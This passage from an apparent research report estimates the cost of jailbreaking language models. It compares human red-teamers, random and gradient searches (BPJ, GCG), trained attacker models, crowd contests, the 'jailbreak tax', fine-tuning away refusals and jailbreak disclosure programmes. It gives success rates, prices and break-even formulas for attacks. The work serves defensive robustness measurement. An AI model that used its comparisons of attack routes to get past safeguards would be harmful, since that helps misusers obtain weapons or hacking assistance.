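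### Both searches rank the weak points alike

Random search also shows where a model is weak. For each pool, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain on Grok and Gemini by how often attacks succeeded. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that the red-teamer made better use of the weaknesses random search had already exposed and didn't find different ones.

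FAR.AI's experiment gave the red-teamer little chance to find anything different, because both pools used the same 67 techniques and the same even split between core strategies. In Li and colleagues' tests, people who could hold free conversations often broke CYGNET, a defence that had looked unbreakable in automated tests. The close agreement in FAR.AI's experiment may hold only when the person and the program choose from the same list. It is also based on only ten data points across two models.

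Within those limits, a developer could use cheap random testing to decide which domain to fix first, but it would give a poor idea of how exposed the model is. Random search suggests that fewer than 2% of these combinations are universal jailbreaks on Gemini, but among those an expert would try, the share is almost half.

### Costs and attacks outside the test

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $58 doesn't include the work of collecting 67 techniques, adapting them and writing the software that combines and grades them. People also chose which techniques were worth including, so even the "random" search began with a good deal of expertise. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the dollar figures as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not as a market price.

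All the expert attacks came from one person, so the test can't show how much experts differ. Another red-teamer might have beaten random search by a factor of 5 or 50.

FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks such as BPJ and GCG, because a separate search for each attack and request would have cost too much. Gleave thinks such searches work best when a persuasive prompt already gets past most of the safeguards and the search only has to make it reliable. In Gleave's experience, a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, but it takes weeks. At $100 an hour, each 40-hour week of that work would cost $4,000.

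The first version of the leaderboard doesn't include open-weight models. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Gleave also said a section on these models would follow once the researchers had settled on a fair standard. In November, FAR.AI published its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro separately. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports the share of requests the model answered, which can't be compared with the leaderboard's prices.

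Newer closed models have also replaced those that FAR.AI tested in July. For some of the newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be turned into the price of a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether the same attack would work on the next request.

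## Which real attacker does each kind of test represent?

FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has a toolkit, pays by the query and never loses an account. Few real people fit that description. Every test of safeguards represents some kind of attacker, even if the researchers never describe one, and its result is a poor guide to how attackers in very different situations would fare.

### Five questions about an attacker

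A threat model for these tests needs to answer five questions:

- What does the attacker want? It could be one harmful answer, a method that works repeatedly, or one action by somebody else's AI agent, such as a payment.
- What access do they have? They may have only a chat window, or they may control the system prompt or hold the weights.
- What do they learn from a failed attempt?
- How much would it hurt them to get caught or banned?
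- What money, time, computers and skill do they have?

Someone who hides instructions in an email to a stranger's AI assistant wants the assistant to take one action, and may never find out why an attempt failed. But they may be able to buy the same assistant and practice on it, which would give them much of the feedback that Gray Swan's contestants had. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon sees every reply, but has far more to fear if an investigator reads the conversation.

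| Test | Nearest real attacker | Usual feedback | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static public prompts | A casual user who copies a jailbreak | One reply per prompt | Rewording after a refusal |
| Crowd contests | Many curious people with spare time and small incentives | Replies, sometimes with a verdict | Bans, and people with criminal motives |
| Paid experts | A skilled, motivated individual | Full replies | The need to stay unnoticed |
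| Black-box search | A programmer with disposable accounts | Replies, or only whether a filter blocked the query | Lost accounts, and often the work of building the tool |
| Gradient attacks | Someone who holds the weights | Gradients and token probabilities | The option of training the refusals away |
| Trained attacker models | A state or large company | Verdicts, often with token probabilities | Spying, bribery and theft of weights |

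Some static tests are too weak to represent even the casual user. *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC at West Point, 2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism, using no jailbreaks and one question per conversation. Changing only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research, raised the share of requests that the models complied with from 17% to 42%. Many people would try changing their stated reason after a first refusal. In addition, 15% of the responses included a warning about the danger but still gave the content, and a grader that only looks for refusal phrases could count these as refusals.

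A crowd's pooled result overstates what one person could do. But it is a good way to estimate whether somebody will post a working jailbreak within a month of a model's release, because hundreds of people trying at once reasonably represent the attackers on the internet.

Paid experts, like Li and colleagues' red-teamers, usually know more about language models than about weapons. A trained biologist could ask narrower questions that look more like ordinary work, and would need less from each answer.

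A trained attacker model like GPT-Red is an imperfect stand-in for a foreign government. A government wouldn't have OpenAI's inside access, so it would have to train its attacker against open models or whatever models it could query without getting banned. But it could also try to recruit an employee or steal the weights, which no prompt-based test covers.

### Testers who can't get banned

Developers do much of their testing before release, when some defences may be missing. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a pre-release model with all its planned safeguards may still lack OpenAI's policy enforcement and its systems for detecting and responding to misuse. Only tests on the released product cover these defences, and by then real attackers can reach the product too.

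Exemptions from bans, like the one AISI had for BPJ, have a similar effect. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its filters to resist less skilled people with smaller query budgets, who would struggle to implement BPJ. Some testers also know more about the defence than an outsider would. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, gave their attacker model the methods section of the paper that proposed each defence. These advantages make an attack look cheaper than it would be for most criminals.

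The consequences of a ban depend on who receives it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption. For an organisation like that, a closed account is a minor business expense. A person at home planning an attack has more to lose, because companies sometimes report users to the authorities, as Anthropic did in some of the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

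Suppose each blocked message has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an investigation that identifies the sender. Someone who works by hand and triggers 200 blocks has a 2% chance of being identified. Someone who runs an automated search that triggers 165,000 blocks, the number assumed earlier for BPJ, would almost certainly be identified. The automated search may therefore be the worse choice for an attacker who needs to stay anonymous, even if it costs less in query fees.

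Attackers who get past every filter still have to do something with the answers, and that can expose them. Tests of safeguards don't measure this risk. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

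### Attackers can choose another model

An attacker who wants help with hacking can use an open-weight model instead of breaking the best-defended model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open and closed models on hacking tasks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

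Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused, but they got past its refusals by asking again a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Paying for a jailbreak of a closed model therefore makes sense only if that model can do something the open ones can't. If GLM-5.2 is good enough for a task, raising the price of breaking Claude from $700 to $7,000 doesn't stop an attacker who knows about GLM-5.2. For hacking, strong safeguards on a closed model seem to give defenders roughly four to seven months.

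They may provide more time on the hardest tasks. CTC at West Point cites a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. AISI also cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Its results cover only hacking, so the lag in biology or chemistry could be quite different.

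### Attackers who hold the weights

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need jailbreaks, because further training can remove the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That figure dates from 2023, and today's leading open models are much larger. CTC at West Point says there is no public evidence on whether the newest ones resist such training. However, people have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Most attackers wouldn't need to spend even $200, because altered copies are available on the same public sites as the originals. Two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable.

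Gradient attacks therefore have a narrower use than the table suggests. Attackers who run the model themselves have little reason to spend half an hour of GPU time tuning a string for each request. A gradient search makes more sense when the target is someone else's copy, such as a company's email assistant built on an open model. The attacker can study an identical model but can't retrain the one that reads the email. The *Claudini* attack on Meta-SecAlign fits this case. The other plausible user hopes that a string tuned on an open model will also work on a closed one, but transfer rates have mostly been low.

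### Is a jailbroken answer worth having?

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

They count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect the result.

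It's hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, then tried eight jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. PAIR's rewritten prompts cut its accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%, though some of that loss may have come from rewrites that changed the problem. Accuracy fell by almost nothing when the prompt was filled with examples of the model answering forbidden questions, or when the model was retrained to answer again.

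A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Lower accuracy can make an attack much more expensive. If a successful jailbreak costs $2 and the answers keep only 9% of their normal accuracy, the attacker pays about $22 for what $2 would buy from an attack that didn't reduce accuracy.

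Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, was no smaller for the larger models. Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the tax shrank steeply from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The two results may be compatible, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. A more capable model can learn to read a cipher, but it can't recover details that an attack removed by rewriting the question.

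Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the 7.7% average for Opus 4.6 isn't the most useful figure for an attacker. The next table covers the jailbreaks that often got past them in a test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models.

| Jailbreak | Prompts that got past the filter | Loss of ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPJ | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Closest competitor, written by a red-teaming organisation | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
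| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |

People who work by hand therefore still get noticeably less capable answers from the best-defended models, while someone who can run BPJ loses almost none of the model's ability. This is probably because BPJ leaves the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also found that BPJ texts that fooled the filter more thoroughly didn't reduce the model's ability any more than the others did.

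Even a small tax can matter in a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task correctly 60% of the time if nobody corrects its mistakes. A 7.7% tax on each step lowers that to 27%. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 40% with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training. Across all five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

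These measurements used harmless biology questions and only Claude models. An expert could catch some of the errors that a beginner would follow, so the same drop in accuracy protects more against beginners than against experts.

### How real misusers behave

Much of the misuse that companies report involves requests that need no jailbreak. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the people it catches "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes influence operators who had ChatGPT extract usernames, format worksheets and write code to automate logins on social media. A filter that blocked such requests would also block many ordinary office tasks.

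An operation can continue even when a model refuses to help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT wouldn't help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different points in their work, as one would expect if refusals vary between companies.

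Hackers seem to get more out of AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found people using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Its September 2026 report also covers biological misuse and conventional weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model by training on its outputs. Stronger safeguards may have kept misusers away from those two, but they were also newer, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

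Real attackers also use jailbreaks. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Microsoft sued ten members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in January 2025, accusing them of a scheme to bypass the protections on its OpenAI services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. An organisation needs only one member who can find a jailbreak if it can teach the technique to the others. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, though the count doesn't show how many needed a jailbreak.

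Company reports can't show how much misuse depends on jailbreaks, because they include only people the companies caught and chose to write about. A careful person who rewords questions until they look harmless may never appear in one, and someone running a private copy of an open model leaves nothing for its developer to find. The published cases probably overrepresent people who were careless or who worked on a large scale.

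### What skilled outsiders report

Developers also depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks, and the rules for reporting them are unclear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete reporting route. Both companies use bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

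Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Researchers also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies and the usual protections for security researchers may not apply.

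A skilled person may avoid looking for jailbreaks entirely, or may find one and either post it on X or keep it private. Keeping it private leaves the weakness in place for the next person to find. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the finder from warning other companies. Those companies may need the warning most, because jailbreaks that work on the best-defended models often work on others too.

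Public records of the effort needed to break a model are therefore incomplete. If nobody has published a jailbreak for a system, skilled people may have failed to find one, or they may have found one and signed an agreement not to disclose it.

Some secrecy is justified, because a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer fixes it can help attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists this among the hazards of red-teaming. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the system he is criticizing.

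Anthropic already has a more open channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks, which it set up after an alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other subjects. Eventually, they also want an independent body to receive reports, grade them by one standard and publish how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks. Those times would help show how many times an attacker can use a jailbreak before it stops working.

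## Do compute-based measures underestimate how cheaply skilled people find exploits?

Compute-based measures nearly always overestimate the compute a skilled person needs to find an exploit, because a person at a keyboard uses almost none. Whether they also overestimate the dollar cost depends on the target. Automated attacks are often cheaper than skilled people on weakly defended models. On the best-defended models, the published figures are close enough that which is cheaper depends on which costs you include.

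### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one doesn't

Let *C*ₐ be what attacker *a* must spend to break a system, where an attacker is a person, team or program together with whatever they know at the start. The cost that matters for safety is the smallest of these:

*C* = min *C*ₐ, taken over all attackers *a*.

If one program breaks a system for $40 and another fails after spending $500, then *C* is at most $40. The failure shows only that the second program needs more than $500, and a skilled person might still need just $25. Testing more methods can only lower the estimate of *C*.

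An automated attack's cost can therefore be too high as an estimate of *C*, but it can't be too low if the researchers counted it correctly. They can get the count wrong in several ways:

- **They leave out fixed costs.** FAR.AI's prices, for instance, exclude the work of building its toolkit.
- **They count false successes.** If a judge model accepts a harmless answer, the reported cost is for something easier than a jailbreak.
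- **They report a lucky run.** A search that succeeds on its third try might usually need 300, so a limit on the expected cost requires repeated runs.

*C* also depends on what the attacker already knows. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, *C* is a few cents for everyone who has read the post. A useful estimate has to specify the attacker, for example "an experienced red-teamer who doesn't yet have a jailbreak for this model".

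### Why the overstatement could be large

Compute-based measures assign no compute to the knowledge people bring from other models, just as they assign none to a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks. The prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe suggests how much that knowledge can help. Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked about 12% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break in the contest. Someone with ten such attacks for the same scenario could try them all on Opus in ten queries, with no search, and would have a 72% chance that at least one worked if their successes were independent.

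People also use channels that an algorithm doesn't search, as Microsoft's testers did with images and Li and colleagues' red-teamers did with conversations.

Reusing an attack template costs almost nothing. *The Trojan Example* (2025) describes an attack in which a cheap model fills in a template and revises it up to five times. With GPT-4o as the target, all five rounds cost $0.0185 per request tried. The paper calls this the price per jailbreak, but at a 70% success rate each jailbreak would cost about $0.026. Most of the success came from the template itself, since a single try worked on more than 70% of requests for most of the models tested.

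### Why people can still cost more

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers across the United States attacked two versions of GPT-5-Mini. They received base pay plus a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, and could revise their attacks after each failure. The last two columns below show total attempts divided by the number of tasks broken, and what those attempts would cost if each took one minute of work paid at $20 an hour.

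| Target | Tasks broken | Attempts per task | Attempts per broken task | Cost per broken task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 91 | $30 |
| Hardened version | 11.7% | 52 | 448 | $149 |

The share of tasks broken fell by a factor of three, but the work per success rose by a factor of five because the workers tried harder and failed more often. Counting only the successful attacks would leave out most of this work. The hired workers were not necessarily experts, so a skilled person might need far fewer attempts, though at a higher wage.

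Automated attackers are also improving quickly. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small open model to talk a larger assistant, a version of Qwen2.5-32B, into misusing its tools, for example by revealing credit card details. The attacker had no tools and learned without human examples of successful jailbreaks. On the hardest tasks, which it hadn't seen in training, its success rate rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% after. Training took 156 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, which would cost $312 at $2 an hour.

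The existing comparisons don't show whether people or automated attacks are cheaper. People did better in Li and colleagues' tests and, as a crowd, in the 2025 AgentDojo contest. But GPT-Red beat human-written attacks on GPT-5.1, and BPJ's queries cost only $330. Most of these results measure who succeeded rather than the cost per success. Nasr and colleagues argue that people have the greatest advantage when a defence depends on context or a system is too complex for current automated methods, but a person could still be expensive in those cases, even as the only attacker who succeeds.

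### Converting between hours, dollars and FLOPs

Suppose a person spends an hour writing 30 prompts for a seven-billion-parameter model, and each prompt and answer together take 1,000 tokens. The model uses

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 30 × 1,000 = 4.2 × 10^14 FLOPs.

The next table compares this with the full GCG search from the earlier example, using the same GPU speed and rental price.

| | Person | GCG | Cheaper |
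| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOPs | 4.2 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^17 | Person, by about 860 times |
| GPU time | 2 seconds | 30 minutes | Person, by about 860 times |
| Working time | 1 hour | None | GCG |
| Dollars, at $100 an hour for the person | $100 | $1 | GCG, by about 100 times |

Neither attack changed between the rows. The person wins by a wide margin in FLOPs and loses by a wide margin in dollars.

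At these prices, 10^18 FLOPs cost about $2.80, so an expert's hourly pay would buy 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, enough for 100 full GCG searches. To match the price of one search, the expert would have to find a jailbreak in 36 seconds. *Claudini*'s largest budget, 10^18 FLOPs per attack, costs less than two minutes of the expert's pay.

This assumes that both attacks work. GCG needs the model's weights, and the strings it finds often fail on other models, so no amount of GPU time would be enough to break many closed models. The comparison also depends on the wage. A hobbyist who enjoys the work may not count their time as a cost, which would make the person cheaper in dollars too.

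Ehghaghi and colleagues have a good reason to prefer FLOPs for comparing algorithms. The number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware, while running time can vary by orders of magnitude between set-ups. But their totals don't include a person's thinking, so although FLOPs are a fair common unit for automated attacks, they are misleading when the comparison includes people.

### How many targets make an automated attack worth building?

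Suppose an automated attack costs *F* to build and *a* to run on each target, while a person costs *h* per target. A target here is anything that needs a new attack, such as another model, a patched version or a new task. For *n* targets, the automated attack costs *F* + *an* and the person costs *hn*. The two are equal when

*n* = *F* / (*h* − *a*).

If running the attack costs at least as much as the person, building it never saves money. This formula gives the seven and 41 searches at which BPJ became cheaper.

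An automated attack may also fail on some targets and leave them to the person. If it works on a share *r* of them, each target costs *a* + (1 − *r*)*h* on average, and the break-even point becomes

*n* = *F* / (*rh* − *a*).

Nellessen and Kachman provide real values for *F* and *r*. After training against the Qwen model, their attacker also succeeded on 56.0% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-8B. The table assumes that a person always succeeds within an hour, at a cost of $100, and that each automated run costs ten cents. The last column adds the cost of building the training program, assuming 80 hours of work at $100 an hour.

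| Target | Success rate | Break-even, GPU time only ($312) | Break-even, GPU time and labour ($8,312) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, used in training | 67.0% | 5 tasks | 125 tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 6 tasks | 149 tasks |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 39.2% | 8 tasks | 213 tasks |

On these assumptions, the researchers' time matters much more than the GPU time. Hiring a person costs less for an attacker with a handful of tasks, and building the program costs less for one with thousands. But Nellessen and Kachman say they are releasing the trained model and its code after contacting the model providers. For anyone who downloads them, *F* is close to zero, and using the program costs less than hiring a person even for a single task.

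An attacker can spread the fixed cost over more targets if the trained attack model transfers well to new ones. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a multi-turn attack model called TRACE against one target at a time. It averaged a 72% success rate on out-of-domain tests when trained against gpt-oss-20b, the stronger target, and 69% when trained against Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained against gpt-oss worked well on a Qwen model but less well on Llama. Training against several targets at once produced a more general attack model.

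The formula treats *h* as fixed, but people get faster with practice. If the hundredth task takes an expert ten minutes instead of an hour, the program needs many more tasks to pay off.

### A wrong price can still give the right order

Suppose an automated test estimates that a jailbreak costs $10 to find for model A and $100 for model B, while an expert could find one for $2 and $20. The test overstates both costs fivefold but correctly shows that B is harder to break. That ranking is all a customer needs to choose between the two models, but a developer deciding whether a criminal could afford to break B needs the actual cost.

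A compute-based measure still ranks models correctly if the expert's advantage is about the same on every model. The ranking can change if one defence blocks the algorithm's kind of attack but leaves others open. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In FAR.AI's tests, a random search and a red-teamer used the same list of techniques, and their rankings of Grok's and Gemini's weak points were almost identical (a correlation of 0.93). In Li and colleagues' tests, only the human attackers could hold conversations with the models, and they broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though CYGNET had a perfect score against automated attacks. An automated ranking is therefore most reliable for attackers who use the same methods as the test.

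Timm and colleagues also checked whether their ranking depended on how they calculated prices. They varied the success rate a jailbreak needed from 60% to 90%, and the number of queries in the full test from 21 to 441. The prices changed a lot, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, with Claude and GPT the most expensive. Every version used the same pool of attacks, so this check can't show whether another kind of attacker would find the same order.

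Replaying old attacks is an even cheaper automated test, but it only partly reproduced the ranking from the human contest. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against every model, Claude Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, with 2.5% of the attacks working. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to break in the contest, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were easier in the replay.

Training a model against a test makes the test's ranking of models less reliable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a model without that training might score worse than GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and still be no easier for a person to break.

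### Will people fall behind as models become more capable?

The problem with compute-based measures might disappear if people lose their ability to break stronger models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) forecast this loss in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, where they tested how an attack's success depends on the gap in general ability between attacker and target.

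All the attackers in the study were language models, which imitated human red-teamers by using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo or the persuasion-based method PAP. The researchers retrained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse to attack, then ran more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets, including closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. A separate judge graded every answer, and each pairing's score was the success rate of its best method.

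The researchers measured models' ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. Attackers' success rates rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. Scores in the social sciences predicted attacking skill better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because jailbreaking depends on persuasion.

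A stronger judge didn't make the attackers more likely to succeed within 25 tries, although it was better at picking their most promising prompt. So attackers who can check every answer afterwards don't need an expensive judge.

#### The fitted relation

The researchers converted exam scores and success rates to logits, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A logit is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The capability gap is

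*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and the fitted line is

logit(success rate) = *kδ* + *b*, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

For the forecast, the researchers treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. They predicted that the red-teamer's success rate would keep falling as models improved.

Taken literally, the published *b* of −0.79 gives an attacker only a 31% success rate against an equally capable target, yet the paper describes such attackers as highly effective. The separate lines for individual targets have a median *b* of about +1.2, excluding outliers, which gives 77%. The numbers fit much better if −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%. The table shows the forecast under both readings.

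| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Person's success rate, formula as published | Person's success rate, if −0.79 is the halfway point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 49% | 89% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 80% |
| 95% | 11% | 51% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 6% |

Success falls steeply under both readings, but for a target that scores 95%, the predictions differ by a factor of almost five.

#### How far to trust the forecast

The study had no human participants, and the 89.8% is an assumption. The strongest attacker scored about 62%, so the forecast extends the line well beyond the data. The line also fits the strongest targets worst. It explains 29% of the variation in attackers' success against o3, compared with about 80% for several Qwen2.5 models.

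Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these models' safety training was unusually strict or included examples of attacks. So even within this study, a developer's effort on safety training can matter more than the model's capability.

They also point out that people carry discoveries from one request to the next, which their automated attackers couldn't do, and that training might turn a weak model into a strong attacker. Nellessen and Kachman showed in 2026 that it can, using 156 GPU-hours of training to raise a small model's success rate from 1.7% to 67%. On the fitted slope, that increase corresponds to raising the attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 93%. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but that amount of training wouldn't normally improve a small model's exam results nearly as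 much. A general exam is a poor measure of a specialist's skill, whether the specialist is a model or a person.

Results from human attackers give the forecast little support. In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the success rate of attacks on them (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation (*r* of about −0.7) to a small positive one. Capability may still matter among models from the same company, since the more capable Claude models were harder to break.

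AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similarly weak relation in an earlier contest and attributed the differences between models mostly to the effort companies put into defence. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since its red-teamer easily broke the flagship models of two companies but failed to break those of two others.

Human attackers also improve. In the talk on jailbreaks, Davies said that AISI's testers had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. People can also use the latest models to help them attack, so their abilities rise along with those of the models they target. The forecast is more plausible for someone who keeps using the same tricks by hand. For skilled people in general, the evidence so far shows that strong defences make breaks slower, but it doesn't show that capable models make them impossible.

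### Reporting robustness so that the bias is visible

A developer can't test every attacker, but it can show which ones it tested and what each result proves. The table gives an example for an invented model.

| Attacker | Fixed cost | Effort spent on this model | Result | What it proves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User with 200 public jailbreaks | None | 1,600 queries, $40 | No universal jailbreak | Probably fewer than 1.5% of such jailbreaks work |
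| Five experts, by hand | Years of practice, not priced | 129 hours, $12,900 | One success, after 9 hours | At most $900 for that expert |
| Random search with a toolkit | 300 hours to build | 1,000 attacks, $3,000 | No universal jailbreak | Probably fewer than 0.3% of such attacks work |
| Gradient search on a similar open model | Public code | 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, $56 | No transfer | This method needs more than $56 |

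If the developer published only the third row, readers might think that a jailbreak costs well over $3,000, but the second row shows that one expert needed $900. The developer should also report the $12,900, because someone who hires experts can't know in advance which will succeed. Listing hours beside FLOPs lets readers apply their own wages and computing prices.

When every attempt fails, the table should give an upper limit on the success rate rather than zero. Its percentages use the same statistical bound as FAR.AI's price floor, which puts the success rate below about 3/*n* after *n* independent failures.

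The same reasoning works for hours. If people find jailbreaks at a constant average rate *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*), which is 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. So if *T* hours produce nothing, the average time per jailbreak is probably more than *T*/3. Anthropic's first contest produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, so a similar crowd would probably need more than about 1,570 hours per universal jailbreak. This is an average over the whole crowd, and one member with a better idea could need far less time.
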